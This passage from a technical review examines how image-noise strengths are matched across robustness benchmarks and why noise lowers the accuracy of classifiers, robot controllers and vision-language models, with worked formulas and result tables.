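Matching by SSIM requires only clean images and the code that corrupts them. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) used it in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* to align a new benchmark with the older one by Hendrycks and Dietterich. The new corruptions depend on the layout of the scene; fog, for example, gets denser with distance. For each corruption in both benchmarks, such as motion blur, they set the strength at each of the five levels so that the average SSIM over all images matched that of the older version.

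One of Kar and colleagues' noise corruptions darkens the image and then adds both shot and Gaussian noise. Another combines a fixed amount of shot noise with a varying amount of Gaussian noise. These had no earlier versions to match, so Kar and colleagues only kept their SSIM in a range similar to that of the other corruptions.

SSIM penalises noise much more than blur. For noise with mean 0 that is independent of the image, and without clipping, the SSIM of a patch simplifies to

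SSIM = (2v + C₂) / (2v + s + C₂),

where v is the variance of the clean patch, s is the variance of the noise and C₂ is the same small constant as before. Weak noise is therefore enough to lower the score of a clear sky sharply, whereas blurring the same sky leaves it close to 1.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), which tests models that estimate depth and motion from stereo video, dealt with this by using two SSIM thresholds. Oei and colleagues tuned each corruption until the SSIM was about 0.7, or about 0.2 for the four noises, so that the damage would look similarly strong, and they checked the strengths with a perceptual study. Each of the 20 corruptions has only one strength, because a single model's output on all 20 can fill 2.1 terabytes.

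By the formula above, an SSIM threshold of 0.2 allows 9.3 times as much noise variance in a given patch as a threshold of 0.7, or about three times the RMS error. A threshold of 0.7 for noise would also have been very strict by the standards of ImageNet-C, where Zhang, Prasse and colleagues measured an average SSIM of 0.58 for the mildest Gaussian noise. But once noise needs its own threshold, the match between noise and blur depends on a judgement about how the images look rather than on SSIM.

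RobustSpring uses the same SSIM threshold for every type of noise, so it shows the effect of setting noise strengths by SSIM alone. The table gives these strengths, the RMS errors that the formulas in the previous section predict for them, and the results for three models of optical flow (the movement of each point between two video frames). Each result is the average distance, in pixels, between a model's estimates on clean and on noisy frames.

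| Noise | Strength parameter | SSIM | Predicted RMS error | FlowNet2 | GMA | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.115 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 2.81 | 7.43 |
| Shot | 23 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.16 | 3.15 | 6.74 |
| Impulse | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 2.37 | 4.08 | 6.51 |
| Speckle | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.32 | 5.32 | 6.62 |

The predicted errors are rough for these computer-generated scenes because they assume the average brightness of ordinary photographs and no clipping. Even so, speckle noise seems to reach the same SSIM as Gaussian noise only at a much larger pixel error. This is probably because speckle noise leaves dark patches almost clean, and their high SSIM scores offset the low scores of the very noisy bright patches.

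The type of noise that changes the estimates most depends on the model. It is impulse noise for seven of the nine optical flow models, including FlowNet2, but speckle noise for GMA and Gaussian noise for RAFT. The differences between kinds of corruption are larger still. Brightening changes the estimates of another model, SEA-RAFT, by 0.21 pixels and JPEG compression changes them by 4.02 pixels, although both corruptions have an SSIM of 0.70.

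Oei and colleagues also rely on the match in their scoring. They first divide the change in the model's output by the pixel difference between the clean and corrupted images. They then drop the denominator because, they argue, their corrupted images all differ from the originals by a similar amount. Similar SSIM does not guarantee similar pixel differences. Their brightening adds 0.39 to every pixel value before clipping, while their Gaussian noise typically changes a value by 0.115. Scores for different corruptions therefore reflect input changes of different sizes. Models can still be compared on a single corruption, because they all receive the same images.

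A corruption with one strength parameter can usually be tuned to match only one similarity measure, so requiring two to match does not solve the problem. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues aimed for a PSNR of 12 to 14 dB and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at severity 5. Their salt-and-pepper noise had a PSNR of 11.4 dB and an SSIM of 0.14. Covering part of the image with a large patch gave almost the same PSNR, 11.8 dB, but an SSIM of 0.67, because the rest of the image stays intact.

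### Human performance

A fixed strength parameter can affect two images very differently. Brightening makes objects in a bright photograph harder to see and may make those in a dark one easier. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, therefore measured the damage to each image separately, with the formula

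Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF).

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains in the corrupted version. Δ is 0 for an uncorrupted image and 1 when no information remains.

To test a model, they draw an image and a strength at random, corrupt the image and compute Δ. After many repetitions, they group the images by Δ, calculate the model's accuracy in each group and fit a smooth curve that never rises as Δ increases. The area under this curve is the model's average accuracy over the whole range of damage. People can take the same test, which gives a human curve to compare with the model's.

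The human data come from 7,718 participants recruited online. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog". A noise pattern followed each image to limit further processing in the brain. After excluding people who failed the qualification tests or sanity checks, Shen and colleagues had about 70,000 answers for images with one of 14 corruptions and 50,000 for originals. The noise corruptions were Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform.

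They summarise the comparison in two numbers. The first is

1 − (average human lead over the model) / (average human accuracy),

where the lead counts as zero wherever the model does better. Suppose people average 75% over the range of Δ, and their lead averages 15 percentage points. The score is then 1 − 0.15/0.75 = 0.8. The second number divides the model's average lead over people by the model's own average accuracy. If the model leads in some part of the range, by 2 points when averaged over the whole range, its average accuracy is 62% and the second score is about 0.03. Keeping the two leads separate prevents a model's advantage on light noise from hiding a failure on heavy noise.

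These curves could be used to set noise strengths, for example by choosing the Δ at which people get 70% right under each noise. However, Shen and colleagues found that different types of noise affected people similarly but neural networks differently, so noises that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model.

How hard an image is for people also depends on the task. Recognising a dog in a fifth of a second is easier than naming its breed, which ImageNet often requires. To make the comparison fair, the researchers converted the models' 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories, but the curves do not show how much noise people could tolerate when choosing among 1,000. The groups may also differ in what their images show. If smooth images lose more information to noise than detailed ones do, they will be overrepresented at high Δ, and part of the fall in accuracy could be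 due to their subject matter.

VIF can measure only corruptions that change pixel values in place, which include noise but not rotation or stretching.

### Dividing by a reference model's errors

Hendrycks and Dietterich handled unequal difficulty in the scoring. For a corruption c, let E₁ to E₅ be a model's error rates at the five severity levels and A₁ to A₅ those of AlexNet. The Corruption Error is

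CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average CE over the 15 main corruption types. Both usually appear as percentages, and lower is better.

AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is 88.6%, so a model with an average error of 60% has a CE of 67.7%. If the same model has an error of 40% on a milder corruption where AlexNet's error is 60%, its CE there is 66.7%, almost the same even though its raw error is 20 points lower. Dividing by AlexNet's error rescales the scores without changing the strength of either corruption.

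Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's makes little difference for the three noises, because AlexNet's errors on them are close together. A model with a 60% error on all three would have a corruption error (CE) of 67.7% for Gaussian noise, 67.1% for shot noise and 65.0% for impulse noise.

AlexNet has no influence on a comparison of two models on a single corruption, because both scores have the same denominator. Its influence is on the average. Each corruption's weight in the mCE is inversely proportional to AlexNet's error on it, so the corruptions that AlexNet handled well count for more. A different reference can reverse the ranking of two models, as in this invented case with one noise and one blur:

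| Model | Error on noise | Error on blur | Mean CE, reference errors 90% and 60% | Mean CE, reference errors 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 30% | 52.8% | 58.3% |
| Q | 40% | 42% | 57.2% | 56.7% |

P does better than Q with the first reference model, which makes more errors on noise, and worse with the second. The two rankings weight noise and blur differently, and neither is wrong. Knowing how often each occurs in use would give a researcher better grounds for choosing the weights.

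### Tuning strengths to a reference model's accuracy

Corruption strengths can also be set so that a reference model has the same error rate on each type of corruption. *RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) did this for Continuously Changing Corruptions, a benchmark for methods that keep adjusting a model while it runs. Difficulty has to stay constant as the type of corruption changes, because otherwise a drop in accuracy could come from harder images rather than a failing method.

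The five severity levels of ImageNet-C are too coarse for matching strengths. Press and colleagues interpolated its strength parameters to get levels from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. With linear interpolation, for instance, Gaussian noise at level 3.25 would have a standard deviation of 0.20, a quarter of the way from 0.18 at level 3 to 0.26 at level 4. They also applied two corruptions to each image, one after the other, so that one could fade out as the next faded in.

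They then measured the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 5,000 ImageNet images for every combination. With 21 levels per corruption and 210 ordered pairs of different corruptions, this makes 210 × 21 × 21 × 5,000, or about 463 million, corrupted images.

The program uses the resulting table of accuracies to move from one corruption to another while keeping accuracy near a target. To move from Gaussian noise to motion blur at a target of 17%, for example, it starts at the Gaussian noise level where accuracy is closest to 17%. At each step it either lowers the noise by 0.25 or raises the blur by 0.25, whichever keeps accuracy closer to the target. The benchmark's three targets are 34%, 17% and 2%, and the ResNet-50 averaged 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% in the finished runs.

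The match holds only for the reference model. In the middle version, the accuracy of nine models that were not adjusted during the test ranged from 12.2% for the smaller ResNet-18 to 47.8%. A vision transformer, which differs from ResNets in processing an image as a set of patches, reached 42.0%. Press and colleagues report that the accuracy of the transformers they tested was also stable throughout the benchmark. This stability is enough for their purpose, which requires steady difficulty more than a particular level. But it is weaker evidence that any two corruptions are equally hard for a transformer, because a long run mixes many pairs and the differences between them can average out.

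The reference model also goes out of date. Press and colleagues gave AlexNet's age as a reason for using a ResNet-50, which is now old too.

Training also affects which noises cause a model the most errors, so these can differ even between two models with the same design. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) studied 512 schemes for altering training images, one for each subset of nine ordinary transformations such as shifts and colour changes. The paper described each transformation by the average change it caused in the last hidden layer of a network. For each scheme, it measured the distance from each corruption to the closest transformation that the scheme produced. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, schemes with smaller distances tended to have lower errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

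One of the nine transformations, solarisation, makes some pixels bright. Including it brought training schemes closer to impulse noise but had little effect on their distance from motion blur. If the strength of impulse noise were set by a model's error, it would therefore tend to be higher for a model trained with solarisation than for one trained without it, even though neither had seen impulse noise.

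Mintun and colleagues used the same distance to build ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Training methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new corruptions, although some still beat the ordinary baseline. Two noises that are equally hard for an ordinary reference model may therefore be unequally hard for a model whose training included something similar to one of them.

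### Salt-and-pepper against Gaussian noise

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues report both similarity and accuracy for the same corruptions, so we can use their results to test the matching methods. The accuracies below are for DCBM on ImageNet, where it scores 70% on clean images. DCBM uses the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the web, and bases each prediction on 2,048 visual concepts.

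| Level | Gaussian PSNR (dB) | Gaussian SSIM | Gaussian accuracy | Salt-and-pepper PSNR (dB) | Salt-and-pepper SSIM | Salt-and-pepper accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.5 | 0.58 | 54% | 24.9 | 0.82 | 58% |
| 2 | 21.4 | 0.46 | 45% | 20.1 | 0.59 | 46% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 0.34 | 30% | 16.4 | 0.35 | 36% |
| 4 | 15.8 | 0.24 | 15% | 13.7 | 0.22 | 28% |
| 5 | 13.4 | 0.17 | 5% | 11.4 | 0.14 | 18% |

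At level 5, salt-and-pepper noise damages the image more than Gaussian noise by both measures, yet the model's accuracy is 18% with salt-and-pepper noise and 5% with Gaussian noise. Among the highest levels, the closest match in PSNR is between Gaussian level 5 and salt-and-pepper level 4, where the accuracies are 5% and 28%.

Matching strengths by SSIM works no better. At an SSIM of about 0.58, Gaussian noise is the easier of the two, with 54% accuracy against 46%, but at about 0.23 it is the harder, with 15% against 28%. Because the mismatch changes direction, no fixed correction to SSIM could repair both cases.

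A plausible explanation is that salt-and-pepper noise replaces only 22% of pixels even at level 5, while Gaussian noise changes nearly every value. JPEG storage of the Gaussian images may contribute, but the gap is even wider on CIFAR-10, where the images are not JPEGs. There, DCBM's accuracy is 40% on Gaussian noise at 20.3 dB and 87% on salt-and-pepper noise at 20.5 dB. Its accuracy falls to 44% when salt-and-pepper noise reaches 11.7 dB, which is about seven times the squared error of the Gaussian noise.

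A model may react differently to the coloured dots of the benchmark's own impulse noise.

### How far a reference match carries over

The same data can show whether strengths matched on one model stay matched on another. The table lists eight corruptions at levels where the reference, DCBM on ImageNet, has an accuracy between 44% and 47%. The next column gives the accuracy of a second model, Label-free CBM, which uses the same CLIP encoder but 4,589 concepts defined by words. The last column gives DCBM's accuracy when trained and tested on CUB, a dataset of photos of 200 bird species.

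| Corruption and level | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | DCBM, ImageNet | Label-free CBM, ImageNet | DCBM, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 2 | 21.4 | 0.46 | 45% | 54% | 44% |
| Salt-and-pepper, 2 | 20.1 | 0.59 | 46% | 54% | 46% |
| Random missing pixels, 2 | 21.5 | 0.66 | 45% | 53% | 41% |
| Fog, 3 | 12.7 | 0.53 | 46% | 55% | 41% |
| Regular grid of missing pixels, 4 | 15.3 | 0.38 | 46% | 56% | 31% |
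| Missing rows and columns, 4 | 13.9 | 0.49 | 44% | 50% | 29% |
| Small scattered blots, 4 | 14.3 | 0.74 | 46% | 55% | 23% |
| Large covering patch, 5 | 11.8 | 0.67 | 47% | 54% | 16% |

The match also holds well for the second model, whose accuracies all lie between 50% and 56%. It does not show in PSNR, which ranges from 11.8 to 21.5 dB, or in SSIM, which ranges from 0.38 to 0.74. This is an easy test, however, because both models receive the same encoded image.

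On the birds, the match fails for some corruptions, with accuracy ranging from 16% under the covering patch to 46% under salt-and-pepper noise. A patch that hides part of a dog may leave enough to tell it from a bus, but it may hide the very part needed to tell two similar sparrows apart. Accuracy under the two noises differs by at most 2 points, so at this mild level a match between noises carries over to the new task better than a match between noise and occlusion.

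Robot controllers are a harder test because they differ more from one another. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts under severity-5 noise on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks with 50 attempts each. The first row repeats the estimates from the previous section of RMS error after clipping for ordinary photographs.

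| | Clean | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Speckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated RMS error | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| StableVLA | 96.2% | 74.0% | 71.0% | 80.8% | 90.4% |
| StableVLA, softmax variant | 72.2% | 9.4% | 6.0% | 11.8% | 36.8% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.0% | 32.4% | 12.8% | 38.0% | 85.0% |
| OpenPi-0.5 | 98.4% | 29.8% | 24.2% | 36.0% | 77.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.6% | 67.8% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 84.4% |

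The softmax variant is an experimental version of StableVLA in which letting more of one part of the visual signal through a filter means letting less of the others through, whereas StableVLA itself filters each part independently.

Speckle noise has the smallest estimated pixel error and, consistent with that, is the easiest noise for all five models. But its error is only about a sixth lower than that of Gaussian noise, while VLA-Adapter succeeds 85.0% of the time with speckle noise and 32.4% with Gaussian noise. The other three noises have nearly equal errors, yet VLA-Adapter's success rates with them differ by up to 25 percentage points.

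For four of the models, shot noise is the hardest and impulse noise the easiest of those three. OpenVLA-OFT has the opposite order. With 500 attempts per figure, its gap of 5.4 points between shot and impulse noise is less than two standard errors, so the reversal alone could be chance. StableVLA, however, does 9.8 points better on impulse noise than on shot noise, and the contrast between the two models is too large to be chance if the attempts are independent.

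The published results list the same shot-noise scores for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Spatial and on a second set of tasks, 85.4% at level 4 and 70.2% at level 5, which suggests a copying error. The scores fit LIBERO-Spatial better, because on the second set the model scores only 21.2% with Gaussian noise and 25.8% with impulse noise at level 5.

If the figures are right, the choice of reference model matters a great deal. Tuning the noise strengths on VLA-Adapter would make shot noise much weaker, and OpenVLA-OFT would then seem unusually good at handling it.

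The original OpenVLA would be a useless reference at this severity. It succeeds in 0% of attempts with Gaussian, shot or impulse noise because all three are too strong for it, so its equal scores don't show that the noises are equally strong. A reference model has to score well above its minimum and well below its clean accuracy, so that changing the noise strength visibly changes the score.

### Choosing what to hold equal

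Matching noise strengths is necessary for comparing different noises or combining results from several noises into one score. Comparing two models on one noise doesn't require matching, because both models can receive the same images.

Matching noise strengths by pixel error or SSIM supports claims such as "this model loses more accuracy to Gaussian noise than to salt-and-pepper noise of the same PSNR". The measure must be stated, because matching by another one may reverse the order. Matching by human accuracy is the right choice when a model will take over a task from people and the concern is that it will fail on images they can still read.

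Strengths tuned to a reference model suit experiments that need constant difficulty while something else changes, as in Continuously Changing Corruptions. Researchers can also use them to test whether a new model has more trouble with one noise than the reference does, but not whether one noise is harder than another in general, because the tuning makes the noises equally hard for the reference. Corruption Error does not change the strengths and is useful for ranking models over a fixed set of corruptions, provided that everyone uses the same reference errors.

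## How noise lowers the accuracy of vision models

Noise can make a network misclassify an object that a person still recognises easily. Researchers give three main explanations: noise hides the fine detail that networks use, it changes the size of the signals inside a network, and it moves images across class boundaries that lie very close to them. These explanations are compatible, and each explains something the others don't.

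### Noise buries fine detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Waves of low spatial frequency, which have only a few light and dark bands across the picture, carry its broad shapes, while waves of high frequency carry texture and sharp edges. The power of a wave is its squared amplitude, and the powers add up to the variance of the pixel values.

Noise that is independent at every pixel has the same expected power at every frequency. In natural photographs, power falls roughly with the square of the frequency. A 224-pixel image has room for up to 112 cycles across its width, which gives these approximate shares:

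| Cycles across the image | Share of the photograph's variance | Share of the noise's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 56% | 1% |
| 14 to 56 | 29% | 18% |
| 56 to 112 | 15% | 59% |

Diagonal waves above 112 cycles hold the remaining fifth of the noise and hardly any of the photograph.

Suppose a photograph has a variance of 0.05 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.18, which is level 3 in ImageNet-C. The photograph has about 70 times the power of the noise in the lowest spatial-frequency band, but the noise has 2.6 times the power of the photograph in the highest. Broad shapes therefore stay almost clear, while fine detail is mostly lost.

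Shot and impulse noise also act on each pixel independently, so their random part has the same flat spectrum. When impulse noise replaces a fraction c of the pixels, a pixel value x becomes (1 − c)x + c/2 on average, so c = 0.27 also reduces the contrast of the whole picture to 73% of the original.

Vision networks can use fine detail to classify images. If they used only broad shapes, moderate noise would have little effect on their accuracy. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) removed the low frequencies from ImageNet pictures, leaving images in which people could barely see anything. A network trained and tested on these images still classified more than half of them correctly.

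Another test added a single wave to each image, varying the wave's frequency while keeping its total size constant. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained with Gaussian noise or on adversarial examples were much less sensitive to high-frequency waves. But this training made them worse on fog and reduced contrast, which mostly change the low frequencies.

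The frequency explanation therefore predicts fairly well which groups of corruptions a training method will help with, but it is less useful for comparing noises with the same flat spectrum. For example, it does not explain why the robot controller VLA-Adapter succeeded three times as often under impulse noise as under shot noise in the *StableVLA* tests.

### Stored averages no longer fit

Batch normalisation is a type of layer that keeps the signals in a network on a steady scale. For a signal z it computes

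γ(z − μ)/√v + β,

where γ and β are constants learned in training. During training, μ and v are the mean and variance of z over the current batch of images. The network also stores running averages of them, and it normally uses those stored values at test time.

Noise makes the means and variances stored by batch normalization layers wrong. Suppose a filter subtracts each pixel value from its neighbour's. If pixel values have a variance of 0.05 and neighbours have a correlation of 0.97, the differences have a variance of only 0.003. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.18 adds 2 × 0.18², or 0.065, to this variance. The total is about 23 times the stored variance, so the standard deviation of the layer's output is nearly five times what it was in training. Many networks then set negative outputs to zero, so the wider spread also raises the mean of the signals that the next layer receives.

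Schneider and colleagues corrected this by measuring the statistics again on the corrupted test images. They combined the old and new means as

μ = (Nμ_train + nμ_test)/(N + n),

and did the same for the variances. Here n is the number of test images in the batch, and N sets how much weight the training values keep. No labels or further training are necessary. The mean Corruption Error of a ResNet-50 over all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. Even a single test image gave some improvement.

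A gain that large from changing only means and variances is good evidence that mismatched statistics cause part of the loss in accuracy, but much of the error remained. In the example above, new statistics would return the filter's output to its usual scale, but the photograph would still account for only 4% of the output's variance. The method also works best when all images in a batch have the same corruption, since one set of statistics cannot fit both clean and very noisy images.

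Some networks have no stored statistics to correct. Schneider and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, which did better than the ordinary version but worse than the one with corrected statistics. Most recent image encoders use vision transformers, which have layer normalisation instead. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance from each input's own features, so this mismatch does not arise. But it only rescales those features as a group, so noise can still change their relative sizes.

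*SwordBench* suggests that a simple correction at the end of such a network does not help much. It tested methods for finding a direction in feature space that separates the final features of clean images from those of the same images with shot noise. For SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, nearly all the methods found a direction that separated them perfectly. Removing that direction from the features recovered at most 7% of the accuracy lost to noise, and with some methods accuracy fell further. The test covered only ten ImageNet classes and only the last layer, whereas re-estimating batch statistics corrects every normalised layer in the network.

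### Nearby class boundaries

An image of 224 by 224 pixels is a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and a classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. Suppose the boundary nearest to a clean image is flat and lies at distance d. Gaussian noise moves the image in a random direction, but only the movement perpendicular to the boundary matters. That movement has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is

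Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal number is below a.

Since Φ(−2.33) is 0.01, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 means that the distance d to the boundary is about 0.23. The noise has a length of about 39, some 170 times that distance, but it rarely causes an error because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. With the boundary in the same place, the error rate would be 12% at σ = 0.2 and 27% at σ = 0.38.

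Ford and colleagues used this relation to connect noise with adversarial examples. Assuming a flat boundary, if random noise produces an error rate of even 1%, there must be an error 0.23 away from the clean image. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, would alter each value by less than a sixth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. Adversarial examples then need no separate explanation, because an attacker is finding the nearest of the errors that noise reaches by chance.

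Real boundaries are curved, but part of the argument still holds. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for a given error rate, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from typical noisy images. So if a model misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of an image at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy versions lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary.

The theorem does not give the same guarantee for the clean image. A classifier could be right everywhere within 38.96 of a clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. The length of the noise is nearly always between 38.6 and 39.0, and about 1% of noisy versions would fall beyond that distance. The error rate would therefore be the same as before, but the nearest error would be 38.96 from the clean image. Ford and colleagues therefore tested real networks, and their attacks found errors near clean images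 at about the distances that a flat boundary predicts.

Low error under random noise is weak protection against an attacker. To double the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.47, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would have to fall from 1% to less than two in a million. An ordinary test set is far too small to measure a rate that low.

The flat-boundary formula also fails for heavy noise because it cannot give an error rate above 50%. The concept-based model DCBM, for example, misclassifies 95% of ImageNet images at Gaussian noise level 5. An error rate this high could arise if several boundaries surround the same image, or if a systematic shift, like the one in batch normalisation, pushes most noisy images in the same direction.

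### From ResNet-50 to current image encoders

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 results, ResNet-50 classified 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its average accuracy over the five noise levels was about 29% for Gaussian noise, 27% for shot noise and 23% for impulse noise. These averages come from multiplying its Corruption Errors of 80%, 82% and 83% by AlexNet's error rates, which gives ResNet-50's error rates. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that people coped with noise much better than the networks of that time.

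ResNet-50 was far more accurate than AlexNet on noisy images, but mainly because it was also more accurate on clean ones. Gaussian noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 47 percentage points on average and AlexNet's by 45. The two drops are not strictly comparable, because AlexNet had less accuracy to lose, but they are little evidence that the newer ResNet-50 was more resistant to noise.

Image encoders have improved a great deal since then. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested a very large vision transformer trained on unlabelled web images. They froze the encoder and trained only a simple classifier on its features. The model's mean Corruption Error on ImageNet-C was about 20%, compared with about 24% for its predecessor, DINOv2, and 76.7% for the 2019 ResNet-50. If its error on Gaussian noise were also 20% of AlexNet's, DINOv3 would misclassify about 18% of images with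 that noise on average. But the published score covers all 15 corruptions, so the score for noise alone could be higher or lower. Some of the gain may come from noisy images in the training data.

*SwordBench* tested CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 on the 19 corruption types of ImageNet-C, including the extra ones. Only Gaussian and shot noise consistently lowered the accuracy of all three models. CLIP's accuracy fell visibly from severity level 3 for Gaussian noise but only from level 4 for shot noise, although the two add almost the same RMS error at level 3.

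These results stop at level 4 because *SwordBench* excludes level 5, where noise often obscures the object. However, the noise-trained network of Ford and colleagues still correctly classified most of the uncompressed images with level-5 Gaussian noise it was tested on.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. In the usual design, an image encoder turns the image into a few hundred lists of numbers, called visual tokens, and a language model processes them together with the question.

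*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models under 49 kinds of image change. One of its two question sets was a sample of 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning. On uncorrupted images, the nine models in the main comparison answered 85% to 91% of these questions correctly. The table shows how many percentage points they lost under shot noise.

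| Model family | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 12.9 |

Molmo2, the fourth family, lost 5.6 points at the high level. Size alone does not explain the differences, since the Gemma model has 12 billion parameters and the smallest Qwen model has 4 billion. At the low level, Qwen's loss is only about five questions.

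Saxena and colleagues conclude that these models handle noise and compression well but are fragile to distortion and resampling. Turning images upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average, and the strongest upsampling lowered it by up to 34. The conclusion about noise depends heavily on the strengths they chose. The RMS errors below come from the earlier formulas, assuming that the study's shot-noise scale is a photon scale.

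| Noise | Strength parameter (low, middle, high) | Predicted RMS error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 |
| Shot | 25, 10, 5 | 0.13, 0.21, 0.30 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.11, 0.16 |
| Speckle | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 | 0.03, 0.08, 0.13 |

On this estimate, "low" shot noise adds more error than "high" Gaussian noise, which falls between levels 1 and 2 of ImageNet-C. This is consistent with the MMBench results, where shot noise is the only one of the four among the five worst changes for any model. The mildest Gaussian noise raised average accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, probably by chance.

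The models' average Corruption Error is lower for noise than for any other group of corruptions, at 76.9%. But these errors are measured relative to Gemma 3, which lost more accuracy under strong shot noise than any other model family, and this lowers the other models' scores.

JPEG compression at quality 20 discards a lot of fine detail, yet it lowered the accuracy of the Qwen models by only 0.3 points and the InternVL models by 0.6. The models evidently don't need much of that detail to answer these questions. Noise therefore probably harms them more by adding false detail than by hiding fine detail.

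Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, added one type of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse or speckle) to each image, at levels 3 and 5 of the ImageNet-C scale. Their results are much less reassuring. The table shows scores for LLaVA-1.5, a widely used older design, and for the stronger Qwen2.5-VL, both before any special training against noise.

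| Test | LLaVA, clean | Level 3 | Level 5 | Qwen, clean | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 61.9 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 55.8 | 47.3 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 76.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 73.5 | 58.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 46.1 | 42.0 | 35.0 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 34.1 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 18.1 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 83.0 | 64.0 | 23.4 |
| MMMU (university subjects) | 36.1 | 35.1 | 35.5 | 50.4 | 48.7 | 45.5 |

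Noise lowers accuracy most on tasks that require reading. Qwen loses more than half of its score on TextVQA and nearly three quarters on ChartQA, because letters and thin lines consist largely of the fine detail that noise covers. By contrast, LLaVA loses only 4.5 points on GQA, even at level 5.

Qwen outperforms LLaVA on most tests with clean images, but at noise level 5 it scores lower on GQA, VQAv2 and TextVQA. Image size may partly explain this. LLaVA's encoder takes 336-by-336-pixel images, while Qwen accepts varying sizes and can keep more of the original resolution. Shrinking an image averages away noise, so if the researchers added noise before the models resized the images, LLaVA received much cleaner ones. Testing Qwen on the same shrunken images would show how much of the gap this explains.

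Parikh and colleagues also tested a way to make the models more robust. During training they left the pixels clean, but added Gaussian noise to about 10% of the visual tokens and masked another 2%, and trained the model to reconstruct the clean features from one of its middle layers. At level 5, the GQA score rose from 57.4 to 60.4 for LLaVA and from 47.3 to 53.7 for Qwen.

Some of this gain comes from better performance on clean images. LLaVA's loss on GQA fell from 4.5 to 3.1 points and Qwen's from 12.9 to 10.9. Training a model to recover features cannot restore letters that the noise has made illegible, and on the reading tests the method hardly changed Qwen's loss, which went from 47.7 to 47.2 points on TextVQA and from 59.6 to 59.3 on ChartQA.

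### Answers guessed from the question

The MMMU scores in the table barely change under noise that prevents the same models from reading text in photographs. LLaVA's score rises slightly between levels 3 and 5. One likely reason is that a model can often pick a plausible answer from the wording of the question and the options, without relying on the image.

Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs*, provide a more extreme case. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 3 on the 0 to 1 scale. After clipping, noise of that strength turns about 87% of mid-grey values into pure black or white. LLaVA-1.5, running on 144 of its usual 576 visual tokens, then had these scores:

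| Test | Form of the answer | Clean | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, questions with images | Choice from a list | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| MM-VET | Free text, graded by a language model | 0.320 | 0.155 |

The model kept 93% of its score on ScienceQA, the multiple-choice test, and less than half on the open-ended one. Rossigneux and colleagues attribute the small loss on ScienceQA to questions that a model can answer without the picture. The two tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so answer format may not explain the whole gap. A model that could barely use the pictures would look robust to noise if it were tested only on ScienceQA.

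To check for this, Saxena and colleagues asked the same questions with no image. They defined the visual gain as the score with the image minus the score without it. It averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. They then divided the accuracy lost to each corruption by the visual gain to get the share of the image's contribution that the corruption removed.

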